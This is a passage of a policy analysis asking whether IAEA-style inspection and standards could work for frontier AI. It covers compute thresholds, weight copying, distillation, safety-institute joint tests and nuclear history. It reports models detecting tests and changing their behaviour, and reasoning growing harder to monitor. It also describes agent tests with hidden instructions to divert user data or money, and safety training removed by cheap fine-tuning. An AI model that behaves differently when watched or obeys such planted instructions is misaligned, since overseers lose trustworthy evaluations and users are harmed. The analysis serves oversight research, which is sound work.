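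The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate k from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Two families gave yearly gains of fourfold and fivefold, and the third gave twentyfold. Their full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. They also assumed that algorithms improve at the same rate for small and large training runs, which they could not test. But even at the fourfold rate, the number of chips in the example would fall from 32,000 to 2,000 in two years.

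A regulator could respond by lowering the threshold each year. To keep up with sixfold annual gains, it would have to cut the threshold from 10^26 to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in two years. Belfield says one of the main attractions of a compute threshold is that only a few companies can cross it, and only once or twice a year. A much lower threshold would undermine that by covering many smaller developers that have no dangerous model.

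The developers who discover better algorithms benefit from them first, however, so a covert laboratory limited to older methods would need more chips than the table indicates. Secrecy about training methods therefore helps inspectors, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how low a threshold needs to be.

### Anthropic's figure

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, including some that set performance records. An agency that watched only for training runs above 10^26 FLOP would have missed most of the models a leading developer released that year.

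The disclosure started an argument on the forum LessWrong the next day. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. The post was partly about Plan A, a proposal for developers to share their algorithmic advances while monitors watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier training needs less compute than the planners thought, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. Another user concluded that covert projects would be easier and that a pause could not last as long.

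Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and guessed that Anthropic's largest models had used more than 10^26 FLOP. He estimated that matching one of them would still take about 10^26 FLOP with the improved methods of late 2026. The exceptions matter because the largest models are the ones an inspectorate would most want to catch. Anthropic had not published a figure for each model, but an agency with access to the company's records could have settled the question quickly.

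### Weights, copies and distillation

A model's weights are the closest thing in AI to a finished weapon component, because they are what a thief or a hostile government would want. They are also the worst candidate for the kind of accounting used for plutonium, which can reveal a theft because the stolen material is missing from the store. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the developer's records would show no loss.

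Some developers give their models' weights away. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page offers a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At two bytes each, they take up 5.6 terabytes and fit on one large hard drive. Copying them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 75 minutes, while the IAEA's strictest goal is to detect a diversion of nuclear material within a month.

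A model of this size is too big for a home computer. Compressed to about 1.4 terabytes, it needs roughly a dozen chips with as much memory as Nvidia's H200. That is a tiny cluster compared with the tens of thousands of chips in the training example, and it would be almost impossible to find from outside. Running thousands of copies at once would take a large data centre, so control over chips could limit the scale of misuse even after the weights were public.

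These downloadable models, called open-weight models, are not far behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, matched a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Raschka points out that the gap to the developers' unreleased models is longer, but nobody outside the companies can measure it.

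This lag could defeat an agreement that only covered training. Even if inspectors monitored every frontier training run and confirmed that each developer followed the rules, a developer could legally publish a model with similar abilities a few months later. Nuclear safeguards never had to deal with a state that made plutonium freely available to anyone.

Publishing a model's weights also weakens any check on its safety features, because an inspector can certify the version in the laboratory but not the altered copies. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers broke a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They did this through a company's paid service as well as on downloaded weights, so closed models are also vulnerable wherever customers can adjust them.

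Theft is the other route. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met even the third of the five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. A company at the third level could probably stop criminal gangs and insiders. Only the highest levels are designed to stop a major state's intelligence service.

A model's capabilities can also leave a laboratory without its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. DeepSeek did this openly in January 2025, when it used about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model to improve smaller models from Alibaba and Meta.

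The transfer can take very little compute. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of answers needs about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which eight of the chips in the earlier example could do in a week. The student has to be a reasonably good model to start with, and it rarely matches its teacher in everything, but the training would fall below every compute threshold in use.

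Developers can look for customers who send suspiciously many questions, or mark a model's outputs so they can recognise them later. Gomes lists marking and registries of where models came from as possible defences. These methods are closer to fraud detection than to safeguards, because the evidence is in a company's customer records. An inspector in the student's data centre would see only an ordinary, small training run.

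### Measuring capability directly

If compute predicts capability less well each year, inspectors could measure capability itself. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed doing this with perplexity, which developers calculate from a score called the loss. This loss comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for doing tasks well.

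Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's in return, but argued that the loss is a flawed basis for a limit because it does not reflect reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities, Radar Digital reports. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on the same index, against o3's 149. The companies calculate loss on different texts, so the comparisons are approximate.

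A limit on loss could even make matters worse. Kaplan warned that developers might respond by doing more reinforcement learning, which could introduce other risks. This is a common problem with substitute measures, since people find ways around whatever is measured. Nuclear inspectors mostly avoid this problem because no one can build a bomb from material that can't sustain a chain reaction.

Anthropic proposed combining several measurements instead: what the finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work on new models AI does itself. These measure the danger more directly than chips or loss do. But as with perplexity, someone has to run the model, so the developer has to admit that it exists.

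Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure. Some models can tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour, and full access to weights and training logs does not solve this, according to Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. Nuclear inspectors do not face this problem when they weigh plutonium.

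### Which checks already work?

No one has yet used any of the proposed methods to verify an international agreement on AI. Some of the technology exists, but mostly in commercial products or small experiments.

| Method | What it could establish | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs and building permits | Where large data centres are | Independent researchers do this |
| Chip registry | Who holds each chip | A proposal; export officials already visit some buyers |
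| Data-centre inspection | Whether the hardware and its use match a declaration | No international body does this |
| Re-running part of a declared training run | Whether the developer described it honestly | Tests on small models |
| Audited records of computing | How much compute goes to developing stronger models | Anthropic publishes its own figures; outside audits are a plan |
| Signed reports from chips | Which chip and software are in use | Commercial chips can do it, but no treaty uses it |
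| Limits enforced by chips | Whether a run has permission to go ahead | Designs |

To let inspectors check a declared training run, a developer would save copies of the model's weights at intervals, along with the code and a record of the data. Inspectors would pick a few intervals at random, repeat the calculations and check whether the results matched the next saved copy. They would have to allow for small differences, because chips can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. Repeating 1 per cent of a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 320 chips for 90 days, which a well-funded agency could afford. However, this check cannot detect undeclared runs.

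An auditor could look for undeclared runs by sending puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responded late might be busy with something the operator had not reported. Belfield presents this as a way to protect trade secrets, since the auditor learns only whether the chip is in use. The method seems best suited to chips that the operator has declared idle, and someone would still have to check that the response came from the chosen chip.

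Manufacturers could make inspection easier by building features into chips. Nvidia's H100 can already sign a report about its identity and internal software, which a remote user can check before sending it private data. In late 2025 Nvidia also developed optional software that estimates a chip's location from the time its messages take to reach the company's servers. For arms control, owners could not be allowed to switch such features off.

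More ambitious designs would add a protected component that could block unauthorised calculations. Gomes supports one such design, FlexHEG, but accepts that existing chips are an obstacle because they would keep working for years without it. Governments might also fear that another country could use the component to spy on their computers or shut them down. China and the United States would each have good reason to suspect the other's design.

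The most detailed recent plan for auditing companies relies more on records than on hardware. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its computing in chip-hours, with the type of work, the user, the chips and the model listed in each entry. The company would then publish the share of its computing used to make models more capable. In the paper's example, that share is 66 per cent without an agreement and 20 per cent under one.

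Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. They argue that with further measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all the computing at a company with 100,000 chips, the error over 90 days is about 13 million chip-hours. The original run of 10^26 FLOP takes 69 million chip-hours and would stand out clearly. A year later, the same capability would need about 12 million chip-hours, slightly less than the error, so auditors could miss it.

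| Training run for the same capability | Chip-hours | Share of 100,000 chips over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 69 million | 32% |
| After one year | 12 million | 5.4% |
| After two years | 1.9 million | 0.9% |

The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho has the same weakness. In AI, however, the dangerous amount of computing also gets smaller every year, while the companies' total computing grows.

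Auditors would also have to decide which work counts as capability work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one, so that companies can spend their remaining compute on safety and on serving customers, but they would count doubtful cases as capability work because a company could otherwise relabel its research. Inspectors measuring uranium-235 don't have this problem, because the percentage in a sample doesn't depend on the owner's purpose.

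In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic voluntarily reports how it divides its compute and promises to place outside evaluators inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk staff. This could be a useful trial of on-site inspection. However, a company can dismiss inspectors it has invited, and a rival government would be unlikely to accept the findings of evaluators chosen by an American company as proof.

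AI inspectors who saw enough to be useful might also learn technical secrets. An inspector who reads training code may remember a method that would save a competitor millions of chip-hours, whereas a nuclear inspector can weigh a container of plutonium without taking any away. Developers would therefore want to limit access to the records that inspectors most need.

### How long could inspectors rely on size?

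Belfield responds to the claim that AI is intangible by arguing that frontier AI still depends heavily on physical infrastructure. A company that wants to train the world's most capable model needs vast numbers of chips, a site with enough power and a lot of money, so an international agency could concentrate on the five to ten largest companies. Belfield projected in 2024 that a single training run in 2030 might need 5 gigawatts, the electricity demand of a city of a million people. On this view, it matters little that weights are easy to copy, because inspectors would know a model was coming months before there were any weights to copy.

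Spending in 2026 supports the argument. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). The training run in the worked example would cost only about $140 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, or 1.4 per cent of that. The rest pays for experiments, larger runs and serving customers, among other things. A newcomer with 32,000 chips probably could not discover everything Anthropic had learned from its experiments, but it might well repeat a method that someone else had already published.

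The physical argument is therefore much stronger for new capabilities than for old ones. Belfield accepted that large algorithmic improvements, or advances in training across many separate sites, would weaken the case. Anthropic's figures suggest that the algorithmic improvements have happened, but distributed training is less advanced. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on chips spread over three continents, but the run used less than a thousandth of 10^26 FLOP.

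A rough calculation shows how much time inspectors would have. Suppose they could reliably find any undeclared cluster of more than 1,000 chips, which is optimistic. The time before a given capability slips below that size is:

years = ln(chips needed now ÷ 1,000) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain)

Starting from 32,000 chips, it would take about two years at the sixfold rate, two and a half years at the fourfold rate, and 14 months at the twentyfold rate. A run ten times larger would add only about 15 months at the sixfold rate. Faster chips would shorten all these periods.

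Several of the IAEA's tasks would carry over quite well to AI. States could declare their large data centres and chips, and inspectors could count the hardware, compare declared use with protected logs, and search for undeclared sites by satellite. This could continue at the frontier for as long as the newest models needed exceptional amounts of compute. The work would resemble the counting that inspectors do at ordinary power reactors.

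Other IAEA tasks have no good equivalent in AI. Inspectors could not account for copies of a model's weights as they do for nuclear material, swab a surface to find out which model someone had run there, or set a fixed quantity below which they need not worry. Nor could they confirm disarmament as they did in South Africa, because even a government that destroyed a data centre in front of witnesses could not prove that it had deleted every copy of a model.

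The two-year estimate also holds only if nobody publishes or steals the weights. Publication alone could cut it to three or four months, based on the figures for late 2026. An agreement that relied on counting chips would therefore also need rules on releasing and protecting weights, which would be much harder for inspectors to check.

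## Could linked AI safety institutes set standards as the IAEA does?

AI safety institutes test models directly, so a body built from them would not have to infer a model's abilities from chips and electricity. Lehane suggested connecting CAISI, the American institute, with its counterparts abroad. Several of these institutes have worked together since 2024, and their joint tests give some idea of how well they could set standards.

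### The network so far

The institutes formed their network in San Francisco in November 2024. In July 2026 it had ten members, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026): Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, but Chinese research organisations set up a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in early 2025. OpenAI's September list of partner institutes also included Germany and India, which have no separate seats in the network.

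No treaty created the network, so it can't oblige a government to adopt a test or a developer to take one. It has no known budget or permanent staff of its own. Members meeting in San Diego changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain then became its coordinator in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name leaves out "safety" but describes the work quite accurately, because members had compared ways to measure models and had not tried to decide which models were safe enough to release.

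The network completed its first guidance on best practice in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance covers choosing a test that fits the question, getting the best performance out of a model, keeping logs and finding errors. It is voluntary and intended for independent evaluators. The nearest IAEA equivalent is a Safety Guide, which explains how to meet the agency's safety requirements, but the network has not set any requirements.

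### CAISI since May

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The name changed after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The center still depends on the consent of the companies it tests. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and helps industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

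CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, and had by then renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Access under such agreements can change with the administration or a company's interests.

CAISI is also small. Its operating budget was $15 million, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank that considers this too little for the centre's tasks. The IAEA's regular budget is about thirty times larger, although it covers inspections as well as standards. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to give CAISI a legal basis, estimated that it needed close to $100 million a year. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed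 in January that it could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026).

CAISI's independence became a larger concern in the autumn. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI around April, so the White House may already have been helping to run it when Lehane proposed building a global network around it.

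By early November CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). NIST is still taking comments, until 22 February 2027, on CAISI's draft guide to measuring "uplift", which is how much a model adds to what people could do without it. But foreign institutes would find it hard to rely on a partner whose findings stay inside the White House.

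CAISI's mandate also makes it harder to bring China into the network. The agency must evaluate "adversary" systems for hidden backdoors and foreign influence, work to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards", and guard against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome to American technology. These are ordinary aims for a national agency, but the IAEA's staff may not take instructions from any government. A Chinese institute could reasonably doubt that standards drafted around CAISI would treat Chinese models fairly.

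### Three joint tests

By late 2026 the network had published the results of three joint exercises. The United States took part only in the first, though it remained a member and hosted the San Diego meeting. Singapore and Britain led the later work.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Participants | Largest disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, late 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, and questions in 14 languages | US, UK and Singapore | 6.5 points between institutes on mathematics before corrections; 9.4 points on reading |
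| Second, 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | About 700 prompts on five kinds of harm, in up to ten languages | Nine members, without the US | AI judge and people differed on up to 18.9% of answers in one language |
| Third, 2025, fraud and data leaks | Two unnamed models, with two more as judges | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Nine members, without the US | AI judges and people differed on 15–41% of tasks, depending on judge and language |
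| Third, 2025, hacking | Two unnamed open models | 119 security puzzles | UK, EU and Australia ran the tests | The institutes divided up the variations instead of all repeating them |

The first exercise gives the clearest comparison. All three institutes gave Llama the same school mathematics problems, with eight worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. Singapore measured accuracy at 89.9 per cent, Britain at 94.8 and the United States at 96.4. The teams then shared their code and the model's answers, and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final number in different ways. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The British and American scores were still 1.6 points apart, more than the sum of their margins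 of error.

The gap was larger in reading comprehension, though no one had made a mistake. The test includes questions that can't be answered from the passage, to check whether the model makes something up. Its score combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer the model gives. Britain gave basic instructions and got 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The United States told the model to reason first, spent time improving the instructions, and got 82.7.

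If an international standard required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80 on this test, Llama would need them in the United States but not in Britain or Singapore. A standard would therefore have to specify the instructions, the examples and how much effort testers put into getting a good result. For dangerous abilities the American approach is probably better, because a determined attacker would also look for the best instructions, though no tester can be sure of having found them.

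### Who marks the answers?

The second exercise tested whether two models refused harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. People and a separate AI model marked the answers. Both tested models did slightly worse outside English, and they were weakest at resisting users who tried to trick them. On average across languages, people found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's.

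*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that the judge disagreed with people on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. Often a model gave a warning followed by harmful help, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of a named man's hair would work for a DNA test. The model explained what the test needed and recommended getting legal advice. The judge approved the answer, but the human marker thought it encouraged the user.

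National laws also affected the marking. Canada's institute marked the Cantonese answers, and found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for a copyright violation, because the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. The tests included Mandarin and Cantonese, but no Chinese institute helped decide what a safe answer in either language would be.

The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as email or a web browser. Some tasks were openly fraudulent. Others were innocent, but the agent came across a hidden instruction to send the user's data or money to someone else. One model behaved safely in about 46 per cent of the tasks and the other in about 23 per cent.

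Those scores are imprecise. With 156 tasks per language, a score near 46 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so many of the differences between languages may be due to chance. The two AI judges disagreed with people in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases on average, and were usually more lenient. If all of the first judge's errors had been lenient, it would have reported 69 per cent instead of 46. People disagreed with one another too, for example over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

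Some failures in the hacking tests were the testers' fault. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. A search of the records found signs of faults in the testing environment in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also seem to have mixed up the two models in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. In their analysis, Model E did worse when testers made its output more random and Model F was hardly affected, but their conclusions reverse this. The official summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, contains the same reversal.

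The institutes had said that their main purpose was to learn how to test agents, and they published their errors in detail. This work is useful, and the first exercise showed that sharing code can remove much of an unexplained difference in scores. But the institutes needed weeks of cooperation to get comparable scores on a simple test of an openly available model. Results will be harder to compare for the most serious risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, because the institutes can't freely share the test questions. Canada's institute recommends openness about methods but would withhold the details of such tests. Members would have to trust one another's secret results or agree on a smaller group that may see them.

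### What nuclear standards can take for granted

The IAEA's safety standards are based on settled physics. Engineers know how much heat nuclear fuel produces after a reactor shuts down and which failures could stop the cooling. They can list the sequences of events that lead to a meltdown and estimate how likely each one is. A group that advised the IAEA set a target for existing plants of less than one case of severe core damage in 10,000 years of operation, and a target ten times stricter for new ones.

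Regulators can check such estimates against experience. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. That is worse than the target, but regulators can measure the gap and look for its causes. A reactor may also run for 60 years with much the same design, so the lessons stay relevant.

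AI testers have no comparable list of accident sequences, and developers replace their models every few months. Passing a test also proves less than one might expect. If a model passes a number of independent tests without a single failure, then with 95 per cent confidence:

highest likely failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests

An agent that passed all 156 tasks in one language could still fail about one task in 50. To show a failure rate below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. They would have to start again after any important change to the model, and the result would hold only if the tests resembled real use.

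The formula also assumes that a model behaves the same during a test as afterwards. In the third exercise, at least seven English answers suggested that an agent had recognised the simulation. In one, the agent made up an identity for a government form and added that people should use "such simulations responsibly". More realistic tests may reduce the problem, but a more capable model may be better at spotting them.

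Testers can sometimes learn why a model behaved as it did by reading its written reasoning. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly solve hard problems without showing that reasoning.

### How safe is safe enough?

The IAEA's standards limit the radiation that a member of the public may receive from planned activities to 1 millisievert a year. Researchers estimated how cancer rates rise with dose, partly from studies of atomic bomb survivors, and committees then decided how much extra risk was acceptable. Governments could argue about the limit, but they had a common unit for measuring dose and evidence linking dose to harm.

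AI evaluations lack that connection. A test can show that a model solves 30 per cent of a set of hacking puzzles, but nobody can say how many successful attacks would follow from its release. That depends on who uses the model, what the developer blocks, how quickly other people repair their software and whether criminals already have a model as good.

CAISI's draft guide deals with part of this problem, because uplift is closer to real harm than a test score is. Researchers can measure uplift by giving two groups the same task and letting only one group use the model. Governments would still have to decide how much uplift was too much. They may never agree on one figure, because a country with many AI companies gains more from a release than a country that only shares the risk. The companies set their own thresholds, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier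 AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs solely because they trust an institution.

### Measuring recursive self-improvement

OpenAI's September standards would start with progress towards RSI, which is harder to measure than any of the abilities in the joint tests. The obvious figures, such as the share of a company's code that AI writes, can mislead. If AI makes a fraction p of research work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

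overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If AI makes half of the work ten times as fast, research as a whole goes only 1.8 times as fast. If it does the same for 90 per cent of the work, research goes 5.3 times as fast. An evaluator would therefore need to know how researchers spend their time and which tasks hold up the rest. Someone would also have to estimate how fast a company would have advanced without AI. A fair trial would require assigning research tasks at random to teams with and without AI, and few companies would slow down half their teams to run one.

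An evaluator would also need the company's internal records, including those on how it divides its computing power, and access to models used only in-house. Ordinary testing before release provides neither. In September the heads of several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI laboratories. More than 100 researchers and other specialists welcomed this in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators control their own reports, have no other significant business with the company and never take payment that depends on what they find. They also wanted each company to admit several organisations, so that disagreements would be visible.

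These conditions would make evaluations more credible, and a company could accept them without waiting for a government. The institutes could eventually adopt the conditions as a common standard, but they don't yet share a definition of RSI to give the evaluators.

### What private standards add

Companies have begun to write their own standards. In 2026 OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which is hosted by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that runs shared software projects. Other members include Google, Microsoft, Ericsson, Mastercard and Mitsubishi Electric. Appia plans to turn broad international standards into specific criteria that an assessor can check. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* argues that a common technical language would help national institutions trust one another's work.

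Appia's approach would let companies reuse evidence. If a developer had already shown that its model met the relevant criteria, a bank building a service on that model could rely on that evidence and test only its own part, as Computer Weekly's *Linux Foundation launches Appia Foundation to build standardised specifcations for AI* explains. This would save money, but a mistake in the developer's assessment would affect every customer who relied on it.

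Governments can make private standards binding. American regulators wrote parts of a private engineering code for boilers and pressure vessels into their rules for nuclear plants, so operators must now follow those parts. Governments could do the same with Appia's criteria, and would get detailed technical rules much sooner than if officials wrote them alone.

However, Appia's members write the specifications, and some of them build the models that assessors would examine. The Linux Foundation has left open whether Appia will run assessment schemes or only supply the criteria for them. Its criteria seem most useful for ordinary commercial questions, such as whether a supplier tested a product as it promised. Decisions about whether to halt the development of a dangerous model need to be made by people with no financial stake in the outcome.

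### Starting without a treaty

The best argument for building on the network is that it already works on a small scale. Engineers from three countries, meeting weekly, planned and ran the first exercise in about two months. Governments took eight years after Chernobyl to adopt a convention on nuclear plant safety. If an AI treaty took as long, AI might have changed too much by then for the treaty to fit it.

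An informal network can also change its methods without asking parliaments to ratify the change. Its members learned from the second exercise that one AI judge was not enough, so they used two in the third. Smaller countries contributed too. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks, and several institutes supplied native speakers whom an American laboratory might have lacked. If governments later want a stronger body, they will have people who know how to run tests together and some agreement on method.

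Critics can reply that none of this gives the network any authority over companies. It has no right to see an unreleased model, and its published exercises used models that were openly available or that the institutes did not name. Because developers can decline a test, voluntary cooperation is likely to work worst with the companies that most need checking.

One member, the EU, has stronger powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. The Act gives the network's other members no right of access, but it shows that a government can give its own institute legal powers and still compare methods with the others.

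### What would make it an agency?

| | IAEA | Institute network in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A treaty, the Statute | Political agreement |
| Staff and money | About 2,500 people and over €400 million a year | Members' own staff; no known common budget |
| Standards | Expert committees draft them and a 35-state Board approves the main ones | One guidance document on evaluation |
| Access | Through binding agreements with states | Through each member's own laws and arrangements |
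| Response to a breach | The Board can report a state to the Security Council | None |
| China | A member with a continuous Board seat | Not a member |

To do for AI what the IAEA's safety staff do for reactors, the network would need a permanent secretariat, a common budget and an agreed way to approve standards. Governments could probably arrange these without a treaty. They would also have to decide how much control to give the United States. If CAISI ran the secretariat under its current mandate, other members would have reason to see the network's standards as American policy.

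To do what the IAEA's safeguards inspectors do, the network would need a legal right to enter laboratories and examine models before release, including models that a company never plans to sell. It would also need rules to protect trade secrets and someone to whom it could report developers' violations. National laws could provide some of this. If Congress made the test in OpenAI's June blueprint compulsory, CAISI could examine the most capable American models before release without relying on voluntary agreements. It could then share its findings with other institutes, if American law allowed it.

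US and EU laws cannot force a laboratory in China to accept inspection. CAISI was able to assess GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because the company had published its weights in June. CAISI would need the Chinese government's agreement to examine a model whose weights a Chinese developer had not published.

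## Why did rival states join the IAEA, and would the US and China join an AI body?

The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for an international nuclear authority in 1946, but ten years later it voted for the IAEA Statute, which also grew out of an American proposal. The Cold War had not eased much by then. The conference adopted the Statute on 23 October 1956, the day an uprising against Soviet control began in Hungary. The second proposal was easier to accept mainly because it required much less of the Soviet Union. The new agency would have no authority over Soviet bombs or the plants that made them.

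### The plan that asked too much

In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders decided to keep nuclear research secret and buy up all available uranium until a system of international control existed. The French chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt calls this "a perfect policy of non-proliferation" in *When the IAEA was born* (2006), because it blocked access to both the knowledge and the raw material. He took part in the UN talks that followed and later led France's delegation at the conference on the IAEA Statute.

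The next March, an American group led by David Lilienthal and including Robert Oppenheimer proposed a more lasting arrangement. It concluded that neither a ban on bombs nor inspections would work while governments ran their own nuclear plants, so it wanted an international authority to own the world's nuclear fuel and run the dangerous plants. Inspectors would then have had a simpler job, because any dangerous plant run by a government would have been illegal, whatever its stated purpose.

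The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the UN on 14 June 1946. It now barred any country from vetoing sanctions for a serious violation. Punishment would be automatic, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), and the United States would eliminate its own bombs only once the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build one.

The Soviet government instead wanted a ban on nuclear weapons first and controls afterwards. It later accepted periodic inspections, but not international ownership, which it saw as an unacceptable limit on its sovereignty. Under Baruch's plan, it would have had to open its territory and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Goldschmidt recalls that in more than 200 meetings the delegates never studied how the Americans would hand over their bombs.

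The UN commission approved the Baruch Plan at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented its adoption, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The first Soviet reactor had started up four days before the commission's vote, but Western delegates learned this only years later. By early 1947 the plan had failed, according to the Department of Energy's *International control*, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept working on nuclear weapons.

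China could raise the same objection to an American proposal to cap AI at its current level. On paper the cap would apply equally to both countries, but it would preserve the lead of whichever had the better models when it took effect, so China would want to know what the United States was giving up and when.

### Eisenhower's smaller offer

The American nuclear monopoly ended in 1949 with the first Soviet test. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, and France decided that year to build large plutonium-producing reactors. Goldschmidt says American policy changed suddenly because secrecy had failed and other countries might soon start trading in nuclear technology, which American law barred the United States from doing. He also cites a wish to reduce tension.

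In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the leading nuclear countries contribute uranium and other nuclear material to a new agency. The agency would store the material, distribute it for peaceful uses such as generating electricity, and check that recipients used it only for those purposes. Eisenhower insisted that the Soviet Union take part, but he no longer demanded that it open itself to general inspection, and he did not offer to ban the bomb. Each government could therefore consider the agency without first settling the dispute that had defeated the Baruch Plan.

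The Soviet government still hesitated for almost two years. It first asked for a promise not to use hydrogen bombs, and argued that nobody could neatly separate producing nuclear power from producing bomb material. The United States kept drafting the Statute with its allies and the main uranium producers, and announced in the summer of 1954 that it would go ahead without the Soviet Union if necessary. In August 1955, a UN scientific conference in Geneva lifted much of the secrecy around nuclear power. The Soviet government then agreed to join and accepted the third American draft as a basis for discussion.

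The Soviet Union's motives were probably mixed. If it had stayed out, the United States and its friends would have written the rules alone. By joining, it gained one of the five seats reserved for the most advanced nuclear countries on the first Board of Governors, and helped run inspections that would mostly apply to other countries.

Twelve countries worked on the draft statute in Washington in early 1956, and Goldschmidt found the Soviet delegates conciliatory. The agency they designed would mostly arrange deals between countries rather than hold a large stock of nuclear material itself. Bechhoefer (1959) wrote in *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that "the most significant feature of the negotiations was that they succeeded".

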